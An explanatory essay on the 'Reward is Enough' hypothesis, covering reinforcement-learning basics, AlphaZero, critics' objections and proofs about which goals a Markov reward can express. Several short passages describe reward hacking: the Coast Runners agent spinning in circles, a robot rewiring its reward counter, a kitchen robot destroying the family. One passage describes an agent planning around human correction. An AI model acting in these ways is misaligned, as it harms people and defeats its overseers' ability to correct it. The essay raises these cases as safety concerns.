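# The reward-is-enough hypothesis and whether objectives determine what an agent learns

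## What does the reward-is-enough hypothesis claim?

The reward-is-enough hypothesis claims that when an agent acts in an environment, its intelligence and related abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". On this view, intelligence includes abilities as different as perception, memory, planning and language because an agent that has them collects more reward than an agent that lacks them. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton published the hypothesis in the paper *Reward is Enough* in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. All four work in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

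Researchers have more often defined a separate problem for each ability, such as recognising objects for perception, or parsing sentences and predicting the next word for language. According to course slides about the paper, which are also titled *Reward is Enough*, this division brought great progress in specialised areas but made the pieces very hard to put together. The slides present the paper as a thought experiment about whether the pursuit of reward could be a single problem that contains all the others.

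If the hypothesis is right that an agent's abilities exist because they serve its reward, then what the agent learns about the world may also depend on which reward it pursues.

### The reinforcement learning problem

Suppose a robot collects empty cans in a small building. It starts in a hallway with two doors. The left door opens into an office with two cans. The right door opens into a passage with no cans, which leads to a canteen with five. A run ends when the robot picks up the cans in either room.

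The agent is the program that controls the robot. Everything outside the program is its environment, including the robot's own wheels. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (here a camera image), selects an action (left door, right door or drive on), and then receives a reward, which is a number that measures immediate progress towards the goal. The reward here is one point per can and zero otherwise.

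In reinforcement learning, nobody tells the agent which action is correct, whereas in supervised learning a teacher supplies the right answer for each example. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, Sutton drew a related distinction between a heating controller, which has an error to drive to zero and instructions for doing so, and a reward maximiser, which has to find out for itself what to do.

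The quantity to maximise is the return, which is the reward accumulated over time. Later rewards often count for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. With γ = 0.9, the left door gives a return of 2 and the right door gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the longer trip is better. With γ = 0.3, the right door gives only 1.5, so the left door is better. When chance affects the outcome, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If the canteen has no cans on one day in five, the right door's expected return with γ = 0.9 is 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6.

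A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it has observed. "Always take the right door and drive on" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin in the hallway. A value function gives the expected return from each state (each situation the agent can be in) under a given policy. Under the policy of always turning right (with γ = 0.9 and a full canteen), the hallway has a value of 4.5 and the passage a value of 5. If the robot tosses a coin in the hallway instead, the hallway's value drops to 3.25. The passage has a high value although the robot earns nothing on entering it, because the canteen is one step away. In the conversation with Hanson, Sutton gave the example of chess, where every reward before the end of the game is zero and the value function indicates during play whether the player is winning.

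A simple way to learn is to keep an estimate of the return for each door, starting at zero, and after each run to move the chosen door's estimate halfway towards the return obtained. If the first run goes left, the left door's estimate rises to 1 and the right door's stays at 0. An agent that always picks the door with the higher estimate will now go left every time. Its estimate for the left door will climb to 1.5, then 1.75, approaching the true value of 2, and it will never find the five cans. Learning algorithms therefore usually include some exploration, such as an occasional random choice.

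The last term is the world model, which is information inside the agent that predicts the results of its actions. Sutton described a model as something that takes a state and a way of behaving and gives the resulting state. For the can-collecting robot, it might be a map on which the right door leads to the passage and the passage leads to the canteen. With a map, the agent can plan by comparing routes before it drives them. A world model may be an explicit component of the program or implicit in the policy. It is not obvious how much of a world model a successful agent needs, since this robot can choose the correct door using only two numbers, one per door, once it has tried both.

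### Three claims about reward

Discussions of the paper often run together three claims that could be true or false separately.

The oldest of these claims is the reward hypothesis, which Sutton stated in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum, over time, of "a received scalar signal" (a single number). The lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* present it and the reward-is-enough hypothesis as separate claims. If the reward hypothesis is true, any goal a designer might have can be expressed as maximising some reward. This implies nothing about how capable an agent must be to succeed. Whether the hypothesis is true depends on conditions that mathematicians can state exactly, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out to state them. Sutton told Hanson that he had taken many years to become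 comfortable with the idea, and that he would keep the single number as a null hypothesis for as long as he could.

The reward-is-enough hypothesis is about which abilities emerge when an agent maximises a given reward. In a footnote to their paper, Silver and his co-authors warn readers not to confuse it with the older reward hypothesis, which is about which goals a reward can represent. Bowling and colleagues call the two hypotheses deeply connected but analyse only the reward hypothesis.

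The hypothesis does not specify a particular reward. The *Reward is Enough* slides add that it may hold for many simple reward signals in many environments, so a designer would not need a reward defined in terms of language or planning. Much then depends on the environment. A hallway with two doors requires very little intelligence however large the reward, and the slides describe most environments used in reinforcement learning research as not nearly rich enough. On this account, the natural world is rich enough, and perhaps some similarly rich simulated worlds would be too.

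The wording "can be understood as" also limits the claim. Hanson complained that the paper had too little about internal models and how an agent might build them. Sutton replied that such material did not belong in a paper about the problem rather than its solution, and that reward is enough only for the problem. He explained the distinction using the three levels of explanation proposed by the vision neuroscientist David Marr: what a system computes and why, which representations and algorithms it uses, and the physical machinery. Sutton puts reinforcement learning at the first level. He also resisted Hanson's comparison with B. F. Skinner's behaviourism, which tried to explain behaviour without reference to anything inside the mind. Reinforcement learning researchers, he said, study exactly what goes on inside, namely the algorithms, the value function and the policy.

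The paper's third claim is a conjecture about learning in practice. Silver and his co-authors suggest that sufficiently powerful agents, learning by trial and error to maximise reward in rich environments, will acquire the abilities in question. They suggest that such agents could therefore be a solution to artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the breadth of human intelligence. This is the claim that reached the press. TechTalks published *DeepMind scientists* (2021) under a headline saying that reinforcement learning, a family of methods, is enough for general AI. Hanson asked Sutton whether it was fair to summarise the claim as saying that an agent trying to maximise reward in some general context will become generally intelligent. "It's not unfair," Sutton answered. The *Reward is Enough* slides leave how to maximise reward efficiently as a challenge to researchers in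 the field.

The example of the can-collecting robot helps distinguish the claims. If no reward could express some goals, the reward hypothesis would be false. The reward-is-enough hypothesis could still be true, because a reward can express the goal of collecting cans, and in a large city the best can collector might need to read maps and talk to shopkeepers. If every goal could be expressed as a reward but each reward required only a narrow skill, the reward hypothesis would be true and the reward-is-enough hypothesis false. It is also possible that the best can collector would need every ability on the list, but that no learning algorithm could come close to it in a practical amount of time. In that case the reward-is-enough hypothesis could still be true, but the conjecture about learning would be false.

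Silver and his co-authors build on a definition of intelligence from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". People, many animals and some machines have it, in varying kinds and degrees. The word "computational" excludes the parts of success that come from the body, so a robot with a longer arm may collect more cans without being more intelligent. The definition also makes goals central. Sutton told Hanson that a modern way to formulate a goal is as a reward, so a system with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

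Bowling and colleagues combine McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals with the reward hypothesis, which says that every goal amounts to maximising some reward. If both hold, they argue, solving the reinforcement learning problem is enough to build AI. They add that the converse may also hold, because a system able to achieve every goal would have to maximise expected reward at least implicitly. Their inference is about a system that can pursue all goals, whereas the reward-is-enough hypothesis is about how much of intelligence comes with pursuing a single goal.

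### A general world model and an exchangeable goal

When Hanson pressed him about internal models, Sutton answered that an agent needs a model to get reward, so specifying the reward is enough to make the agent develop one. On this account, an agent's knowledge of the world comes from its goal. A different and very common view is that knowledge and goal are independent.

McCarthy's description of planning programs is a clear example of it. Such a program starts with general facts about the world, especially about the effects of actions, along with facts about the particular situation and a statement of a goal. From these it generates a strategy, which in the simplest case is a sequence of actions. In what McCarthy calls logical AI, the facts and goals are all sentences in a mathematical language, so a user can replace the sentence that states the goal and leave the rest alone. If the can-collecting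 robot worked like this, a user could tell it to look for umbrellas instead of cans without giving it a new map of the building. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the idea that an agent with almost any final goal could have almost any level of intelligence, is easy to imagine in the same terms.

When people supply a program's facts, those facts are separate from its objective by construction. A learning agent acquires its facts during training, and the training objective, whether a reward or some other quantity, could affect what it learns in two ways.

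The reward can determine which experience the agent collects, because it shapes the policy that selects the agent's actions, and those actions determine what the agent observes. Once the robot has settled on the canteen and stopped exploring, it no longer opens the left door. If someone then puts an umbrella stand in the office, the robot won't add it to its map, so the map won't help it find the stand if umbrellas are later rewarded. This doesn't happen when a system learns from a fixed set of recorded data, because its behaviour doesn't affect what the data contains.

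The objective can also determine what the agent keeps from its experience. Suppose a noticeboard hangs in the passage. The robot's camera captures it on every run, but the notices don't help the robot collect cans, so training for that goal doesn't teach the program to store them. An agent with limited memory has to leave most things out anyway. The *Reward is Enough* slides suggest that the world may be too complex to model in full without the focus that goals provide. This kind of selection can also occur with recorded data.

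In both cases the robot lacks information that a new goal requires, but the remedies differ. The robot that has never gone back through the left door needs to go and look, and a larger memory wouldn't help it. The robot that discards the notices may not benefit from even a thousand more trips down the passage if its reward stays the same, but an extra training target, such as predicting the next camera image, might make it retain them.

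## Why might one reward call forth every ability?

Silver and his co-authors argue from what an environment requires of an agent. For memory, to take one ability from their list, the argument has this form:

1. In a sufficiently rich environment, no agent can earn high reward without memory.
2. This agent earns high reward in such an environment.
3. Therefore, this agent has memory.

The same steps apply to perception, language and the rest. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The hypothesis assumes an agent that succeeds at collecting reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". A separate conjecture about learning covers whether anyone can build such an agent. The case for the hypothesis therefore rests on the claim that rich environments make the abilities necessary, which the authors support with examples.

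"Reward is enough" proposes that abilities arise without a reward of their own, because they help the agent achieve some ordinary practical goal. A designer could also produce almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for instance by giving the agent a point whenever it names an object correctly, but the paper sets this version aside as trivial.

### A squirrel, a kitchen robot and a pebble collector

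The squirrel in *Reward is Enough* has one reward, satiation. To stay fed, it has to recognise good nuts, pick them up, choose places to bury them and find those places again. Other squirrels may steal the nuts, so it also has to bluff about where it buried them. Even handling a nut is hard, because nuts vary in size and shape and the squirrel may be old, injured or standing on a branch in the wind.

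The squirrel needs each ability because of some fact about its surroundings. If fresh nuts grew all year, a squirrel with a poor memory might eat as well as any other. "Reward Is Enough" presents this dependence as a strength of its account. A researcher who defines perception as sorting images into classes can say what the ability does, such as telling crocodiles from logs, but not why an animal has it. The reward explains why, since the animal has to avoid being eaten.

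The kitchen robot's reward measures cleanliness, as judged, for example, by a person who occasionally inspects the kitchen. To keep the kitchen clean, the robot has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones in clutter and glare, handle them and remember where they are. "Reward Is Enough" adds that language can help the robot predict future mess from conversation, and that social intelligence can help it encourage young children to make less mess.

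These additions are less obviously necessary. If talking to the children saves one dirty plate a week, a robot has to talk to them to achieve the greatest possible cleanliness, but it may never need to talk to achieve 99% of that. "Reward is enough" refers sometimes to maximising reward and sometimes to performing well. Its argument is much stronger for maximising reward, which requires every ability that helps at all. An agent with limited memory and computing time is unlikely to reach the maximum in a complex world. It might even do better without language if it used the memory for washing up instead.

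The pebble collector gets one point for each round pebble. At first it needs to recognise pebbles and find its way to beaches, and it will do better if it understands how the tides move them. To collect more, it might persuade people to help, use vehicles, quarry stone and shape it into new pebbles, or found a corporation. Nobody would choose this reward in order to produce intelligence, and "Reward is Enough" uses it to suggest that the choice of reward matters little. Similarly, the paper argues that a squirrel rewarded for survival time or avoiding pain, or a robot rewarded according to a healthy eating index, should still develop perception, movement and manipulation. Unlike a squirrel, which can eat only so much, the pebble collector has no obvious limit on its reward, so further ability keeps earning it more.

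### How the argument treats particular abilities

"Reward is enough" then takes abilities that researchers have usually defined by separate problems and redescribes each as a way of earning reward. It defines knowledge as any information internal to the agent, including the parameters used to select actions or predict reward. An agent needs some knowledge from the start, as a newborn gazelle does to escape a lion. It has to learn the rest, because nobody can tell in advance what situations it will face.

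"Reward is enough" treats other people and animals as part of an agent's environment, and argues that an agent that can anticipate and influence them will usually get more reward. Game theorists often describe social intelligence instead as an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to pick each option a third of the time, and a player who does this breaks even on average against anyone. But against an opponent who always plays rock, a reward maximiser learns to play paper and wins every round.

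"Reward is Enough" treats language similarly. It acknowledges that training systems to predict text has produced much progress, but doubts that prediction covers everything people do with language. A salesperson chooses words for their effect on the customer, while a miner needs to talk about the stability of rocks and a farmer about soil. An agent that understands a shout of "danger" avoids a loss, and one that can say "fetch" to a dog gets things brought to it.

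Silver and his co-authors consider generalisation by a single agent in a single environment that never quite repeats itself, whereas the term usually means carrying a solution from one task to another. A fruit-eating animal may meet a new tree every day, and may also have to cope with an injury or a drought. To avoid going hungry, it has to apply past experience to situations that differ from the past.

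"Reward is enough" also attributes general intelligence, the ability to achieve many goals in many contexts, to the pursuit of a single reward. An animal whose only reward is low hunger still has to forage, fight and flee, and each of these is a temporary goal. An artificial agent rewarded only for battery life might need an equally wide range of subgoals. This generality extends only to goals that help the agent earn its reward. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would learn to negotiate if negotiation brought in pebbles, but it would have no reason to learn to compose music unless that brought in pebbles too.

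### AlphaZero

"Reward is enough" uses AlphaZero as its main example of a real system. AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), made by the AI company DeepMind, where all four authors worked. Earlier researchers on computer Go had used separate methods for parts of the game such as openings, tactics and endgames, and had great difficulty combining them. AlphaZero has a single reward, given only when the game ends: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

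Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described how the program learns. A neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, takes a board position and returns two things: a probability for each move, written p, and an estimate of the final result, written v. During training, the program also runs 800 simulated continuations before each move. They concentrate on moves that the network rates highly and that the program has not yet tried often. The search then produces its own move probabilities, π, from how often it tried each move. When the game is over and the result z is known, the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce

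(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term shrinks as the estimate v approaches the real result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search.

AlphaZero began with random moves and played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second while Stockfish examined 70 million, so it depended far more on choosing well which moves to consider. During training it also began to play all twelve of the most popular human openings, without having seen a human game. According to *Reward is Enough*, it learned to balance influence against territory in Go, and it learned about king safety and piece mobility in chess.

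Sutton used the same example in the AIhub conversation when Hanson doubted that anyone could identify the rewards behind singing, dancing or wanting a telephone. Sutton replied that AlphaZero starts with only the goal of winning and learns subtle concepts such as control of the king's side.

AlphaZero is good evidence that one reward can produce many skills and that the skills will work together. It is much weaker evidence that reward produces knowledge of the world, because its designers gave it "perfect knowledge of the game rules". Silver, Hubert and colleagues explain that the search used these rules to work out the position after any sequence of moves, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. The designers also matched the network's structure to the grid of the board and blocked illegal moves. AlphaZero therefore had a perfect world model before its first game. It had to learn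 to judge positions and choose moves, but not what its moves would do, so it does not test Sutton's claim that the need for reward makes an agent develop a model.

Herbert Roitblat goes further in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), concluding that AlphaZero owes its success largely to its designers. It did not have to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns or that it could search a tree of moves. Roitblat also sees no evidence that it could learn a board game such as Monopoly.

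### Why prediction, imitation and evolution are not enough

Silver and his co-authors also explain why they prefer reward to other general principles. They object that prediction gives an agent no way to choose actions. An agent could predict its observations perfectly and still have no reason to turn left rather than right. This is correct, but it shows only that an agent needs a goal as well as predictions. It could learn almost everything it knows by prediction and use reward only to decide how to act on that knowledge.

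*Reward is Enough* accepts that a system might acquire all human abilities by imitating enough human data, but doubts that imitation would extend to goals people don't have or behaviour they have never shown. Even a very long recording of squirrels gathering nuts, for example, is unlikely to contain instructions for building a nut harvester. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) made a similar case against relying on human data and repeated that a single reward might be enough for broadly capable intelligence. They also conceded that reinforcement learning agents had not yet moved from simulators with precise rewards to open-ended problems in the real world, and that systems trained on human text had become competent at a far wider range of tasks.

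"Reward is Enough" treats evolution as an instance of its hypothesis, in which reproductive success is the reward, and mutation and crossover are the method of maximising it. Designers of AI can choose other rewards and faster methods. Evolution may also explain only the brain a baby is born with, while learning by trial and error explains how that brain becomes an adult's. Another candidate objective is minimising free energy, which comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that brains work to reduce surprise. The paper argues that this objective cannot direct an agent towards many different goals, so it may miss abilities that a particular goal requires, such as the tactics needed for checkmate.

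None of this establishes that an agent will learn from reward in a reasonable time. "Reward Is Enough" offers no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency, which is how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience. The speed depends on the environment, the algorithm and the assumptions built into it, and in some constructed environments learning fails. For example, if an agent faces a six-digit combination lock and only the correct code earns a reward, it needs about half a million attempts on average, because each failed attempt rules out only one code. How often real environments resemble the lock depends on how much information their reward signals contain.

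### Does the environment do the explaining?

Roitblat compares the hypothesis to explaining how people get rich by saying that they want to be rich. People can want money without knowing how to get it, and the way to get it depends on the environment. The can-collecting robot needs far more intelligence in a large city than in a hallway with two doors, yet the reward is one point per can in both places, so the reward cannot explain the difference.

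Silver and his co-authors agree that the friends, teachers and tools an agent meets will shape its abilities, but they say they are asking a more profound question, which is what general objective could give rise to all forms of intelligence. The course slides titled *Reward is Enough* suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might have been a better name, and it probably would have been. A robot in a city has no reason to learn to read maps if nothing it does is rewarded, so the reward helps to explain why it acquires abilities at all. But Silver and his co-authors also expect many different rewards to produce much the same abilities. If they are right, the environment has to be most of the explanation for any particular ability.

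Roitblat also questions how reward could produce new behaviour, since it only selects among actions that are already available. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. Sutton's reply to Hanson, that a simple goal can lead to enormous complexity, partly answers this. AlphaZero's designers supplied an encoding of 4,672 possible chess moves but no openings or plans, and the program found those by combining moves. Selection can evidently produce new sequences from existing actions. It cannot give the mouse wings, and "Reward is enough" does not claim that it can, since the paper treats an agent's body as part of its environment.

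### Is the claim too vague to fail?

Roitblat also calls the hypothesis circular. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and achieving goals means maximising reward, then saying that intelligence comes from maximising reward explains nothing. Roitblat compares this to the bachelor in Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sutton's remark to Hanson that a reward maximiser is intelligent "almost by definition" makes the charge easier to defend.

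The circularity charge holds against the hypothesis's general statement about intelligence, but not against its claims about the specific abilities it covers, because these have their own definitions. It isn't true by definition that a good pebble collector can understand speech. If somebody built one that outperformed all others in a rich world but couldn't understand speech, that would count against the hypothesis.

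The charge of vagueness is harder to deny, because "Reward is enough" gives no measure of how rich an environment has to be. If an agent earned high reward without learning language, the authors could always reply that its environment was not rich enough. The statements that a reward signal "may" require an ability, or that a squirrel "presumably" needs one, add to the vagueness. To test the hypothesis, a critic would need a measure of richness that doesn't refer to the abilities themselves and a prediction of which abilities should appear at which level.

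Some abilities may also serve no reward. Roitblat borrows an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who criticised the habit of finding a purpose for every feature of an organism. When an architect supports a dome on arches, roughly triangular spaces appear between the arches, and artists decorate them. The arches are there to support the dome, not to create spaces for decoration. Likewise, an animal could have an ability as a by-product of others. Silver and his co-authors allow for some exceptions by saying that reward can account for "most if not all" abilities, but they offer no way to tell which abilities are by-products.

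### Behaviourism and economic man

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that the hypothesis revives two failed theories. One is behaviourism, whose stimuli, responses and reinforcements correspond closely to the observations, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning. The other is *Homo economicus*, the economic model of a person as a perfectly rational seeker of wealth.

*Reward is Enough* anticipates the comparison with behaviourism, noting that a reinforcement learning agent may construct and use internal state. Glukhov responds that even radical behaviourists allowed for internal states and merely thought them secondary. That is fair as history, but internal states are not secondary in the hypothesis, which claims that an agent needs memory, knowledge and plans to earn reward. In the AIhub conversation, Sutton admitted to not having studied the behaviourism controversy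 carefully, and granted that talk of reward can seem demeaning, as if life were only pleasure and pain. Sutton compared it to the idea that people consist of atoms, which most of us have learned to live with.

The comparison with economic man rests on evidence about how people behave. A typical innovator can expect little or no financial gain, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society, and a typical criminal would earn more over a lifetime in legal work. Glukhov takes both as cases in which people do not maximise a reward. Hanson described a similar case to Sutton, in which researchers trained rats to press a lever for food and then put a bowl of free food at the back of the cage. The rats ignored the bowl and kept pressing the lever. They ate from the bowl only when the lever was locked, and then went straight back to check the lever.

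Sutton answered that "we don't know what our rewards are". They probably include intrinsic motivation, such as the value people place on understanding the world for its own sake, and a rat might likewise find something rewarding in the work. This saves the hypothesis from the counterexamples, but if a theorist may add a new reward whenever someone turns down food or money, no behaviour could ever conflict with the hypothesis. Glukhov similarly objects that once the reward includes everything that might motivate an entrepreneur, it seems impossible to say what the entrepreneur is maximising. The problem is less serious for artificial agents, whose designers write the reward down before training begins. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew and colleagues, 2021) addresses a separate dispute about whether all of a person's motives could fit into a single number.

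### Cheap ways to earn the reward

In Glukhov's version of the kitchen example, the robot keeps the kitchen perfectly clean by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. If a crude strategy like this earns as much reward as careful housekeeping, a robot can earn high reward without the abilities of a careful housekeeper.

The example is a good warning about safety, but it is a weaker argument against the hypothesis than it looks. A robot getting rid of a whole family would have to find them, overcome their resistance and keep the neighbours from interfering. It would need perception, planning and some understanding of people, although it would not need the patience to teach children to be tidy. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes mentions a better counterexample in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*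 (2025). In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent ran up a high score by spinning in circles while on fire instead of following the course, so an easier strategy replaced the skill that the designers wanted.

Plants are a harder case for a defender of the hypothesis to dismiss than Coast Runners, which is a simple game. Glukhov observes that if reproductive success is the reward, plants have done better than any other type of organism, since they have the greatest biomass on Earth, with bacteria a distant second. Yet plants live in the natural world, the environment that is supposed to make intelligence necessary. The best reply is that the paper defines the environment to include the agent's own body. A squirrel cannot live on sunlight, so a plant's strategy isn't open to it. But on this reading, what the natural world requires of an agent depends heavily on the body it starts with.

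An agent might also take control of the reward signal. *Reward is Enough* treats reward as an observation that comes from the environment, so the device that counts the pebbles is part of the world the agent acts on. A collector that rewired the counter could record a million pebbles without collecting any. The paper contains no reply to this objection. A defender might say that reaching the counter and preventing anyone from repairing it would take considerable ability, but that depends on how well people have protected it. A richer world contains more problems for an agent to solve, but it may also contain more shortcuts, so richness alone does not guarantee that the agent will need the abilities.

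"Reward is enough" partly answers the kitchen example by allowing rewards to come from human judgement, since a person inspecting the house would presumably notice that the children had gone. Silver and Sutton developed this idea in 2025. They conceded that pursuing one fixed reward does not seem to yield an AI that people can steer, and proposed a reward function that changes with user feedback. Under their proposal, if an agent told to make paperclips began to cause concern, its reward would change before it used up the Earth's resources. They added that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Byrnes replies that a sufficiently capable agent would foresee the correction and plan around it like any other obstacle. His objection is about safety, and he agrees with Silver and Sutton that learning from experience could make such agents superhuman.

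### General abilities and specialised knowledge

None of these critics discusses a tension in the paper. Silver and his co-authors write that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal". They even call the ability to generate intelligence "orthogonal" to the goal, in the sense that many rewards in many environments may lead to similar abilities. Yet in their discussion of knowledge, they say that a rich environment contains far more to know than any agent has room for. Their example is an early human, who would need to know about polar bears and ice if born in the Arctic, and about lions and mud if born in Africa. They say such an agent has to acquire "detailed and specialised knowledge".

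The two statements are compatible if abilities are broad categories and knowledge is their specific content. The pebble collector and the kitchen robot both perceive, remember and plan, but one knows about tides and the other about crockery. But "Reward is enough" defines knowledge to include the parameters with which an agent selects its actions. A skill is then also a kind of knowledge and uses some of the same limited capacity. An agent that is excellent at planning trips to pebble beaches may plan poorly in a kitchen, even though planning is listed as an ability for both agents.

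*Reward Is Enough* attributes an agent's specialisation mainly to its experience and circumstances. AlphaZero fits that description. Silver, Hubert and colleagues used the same learning algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each, and a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. The goal in every game was to win, while the board and the rules changed. To find out how much the reward contributes to what an agent knows, researchers would have to put two agents in the same world and reward them for different things.

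## Can a single number express every goal?

To find out whether agents with different goals learn different things, researchers have to give each agent a reward that expresses its goal. The reward hypothesis implies that they always can. Since 2021, several groups have worked out when such a reward exists. The answer depends on what counts as a goal and how much of the past the reward can take into account.

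### Sweeping exactly one room

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward Alice chooses. The paper considers three kinds of task. Alice might have a set of acceptable policies and regard all others as bad. She might rank the policies, perhaps as great, good and terrible. Or she might rank trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For example, she might want Bob to reach a goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, to get to a halfway point in under twenty.

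They then asked whether Alice can always convey her task with a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest state, action or observation. For each meaning of "task", they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can convey.

Their simplest examples have two states and two actions. To make this concrete, suppose that a cleaning robot alternates for ever between an office and a canteen, starting in the office, and either sweeps or dusts each time it enters a room. Let x be the reward for its choice in the office and y the reward for its choice in the canteen. Its return is

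x + γy + γ²x + γ³y + … = (x + γy) / (1 − γ²)

There are four policies. Write SD for sweeping the office and dusting the canteen, and name the others in the same way. Leaving out the divisor, which is the same for all of them, their values are:

- SS: x(sweep) + γy(sweep)
- SD: x(sweep) + γy(dust)
- DS: x(dust) + γy(sweep)
- DD: x(dust) + γy(dust)

The values of SS and DD together contain each of the four terms once, and so do the values of SD and DS. Therefore

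V(SS) + V(DD) = V(SD) + V(DS)

Suppose Alice wants the robot to sweep at least one room and doesn't mind which. SS, SD and DS are equally acceptable, and only DD is bad. If she gives the three good policies the same value v, the equation becomes v + V(DD) = 2v. V(DD) must then also be v, so a robot that never sweeps is optimal too.

Alice can solve this problem by giving up exact equality. If sweeping earns 1, dusting earns 0 and γ is 0.9, the values are 10 for SS, about 5.3 for SD, about 4.7 for DS and 0 for DD. All the good policies have higher values than the bad one, but the reward also favors SS over the other good policies, which Alice never intended.

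Now suppose the robot's dustbin holds the dust from only one room, so Alice wants it to sweep exactly one. SD and DS must both have higher values than SS and DD. That would make V(SD) + V(DS) greater than V(SS) + V(DD), but the two sums are always equal, so no rewards will work, even if Alice lets the good policies differ in value. Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount factor or the effects of the actions does not help.

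The reward for sweeping the canteen cannot depend on what the robot did in the office. The same problem arises on a grid if Alice wants a robot to pick any direction and keep moving that way, because the reward for a step north cannot depend on whether the previous step also went north. If the description of the state included the robot's last action, Alice could reward it for doing something different in each room. According to Bowling and colleagues, a later paper by Abel and others resolves the example by enlarging the state in this way. The 2021 proof therefore applies to an environment whose states Alice cannot redefine.

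Abel and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They tested it on tasks defined by random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Few people would want a task made of randomly chosen policies, so this is weak evidence about ordinary goals.

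In another of their experiments, one closer to practice, an agent had to cross a grid with a flag in one square and a fire in another, and it sometimes slipped sideways. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. With the usual reward of +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, the agent learned policies that did not quite match them. With a reward from the algorithm, it quickly learned an acceptable one. So a reward can fail to convey a task even when another reward would convey it perfectly.

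### Which preferences a reward can represent

Bowling and colleagues object to defining a goal as a set of approved policies, because an agent whose behaviour is already specified would need little intelligence to carry it out. They instead define a goal by preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Because chance affects which history occurs, these preferences are over lotteries, which assign probabilities to possible histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the lottery it produces is always at least as good.

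Four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice apply to such preferences:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries A and B, Alice prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a chance p of A, and otherwise C, is at least as good as the same chance p of B, and otherwise C.
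- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function u gives each history a number such that preferred lotteries have higher average utility. The zero and unit of u are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

These four axioms are already enough to produce a reward, provided that the reward may depend on the whole history. After a history h, let the reward for the next transition t (one observation and the action that follows it) be the amount of utility it adds:

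r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t means the history h followed by t. If we add up these rewards without discounting, the intermediate utilities cancel and the total is the utility of the full history minus that of the empty history. The robot with the small dustbin could receive a point in the canteen whenever its two choices differ. Bowling and colleagues say that the reward hypothesis then holds trivially. But calculating the reward requires remembering everything that has happened, which may be impossible for an agent or observer with limited memory. Most of the impossibility results about reward, including the one about the cleaning robot, are therefore about Markov reward.

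To obtain a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. For every transition t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B, Alice is indifferent between these two mixtures:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

The meaning is clearer in terms of utility. Setting the average utilities of the two mixtures equal and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

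u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Suppose future A is better than future B by 10 units. If an event t happens first, A must still be better, by 10γ(t) units, unless γ(t) is zero, in which case the two are equally good. An earlier event can therefore weaken or remove a preference between two futures, but it cannot reverse it.

The theorem follows in a few steps. Let B be the empty history, and choose the zero of the utility scale so that its utility is 0. Call the utility of t on its own r(t). Then, for any history h that comes after t,

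u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the usual formula for a return, the reward for the present step plus the discounted value of the rest. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if such an r and γ exist. The discount can vary between transitions, so the theorem also covers tasks that end, where γ(t) is 0, and tasks without discounting, where it is always 1.

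Alice's preferences for the robot with the small dustbin violate the fifth axiom. If the robot has swept the office, she wants it to dust the canteen, and if it has dusted the office, she wants it to sweep the canteen. Her preference between the same two futures reverses, so no γ satisfies the equation.

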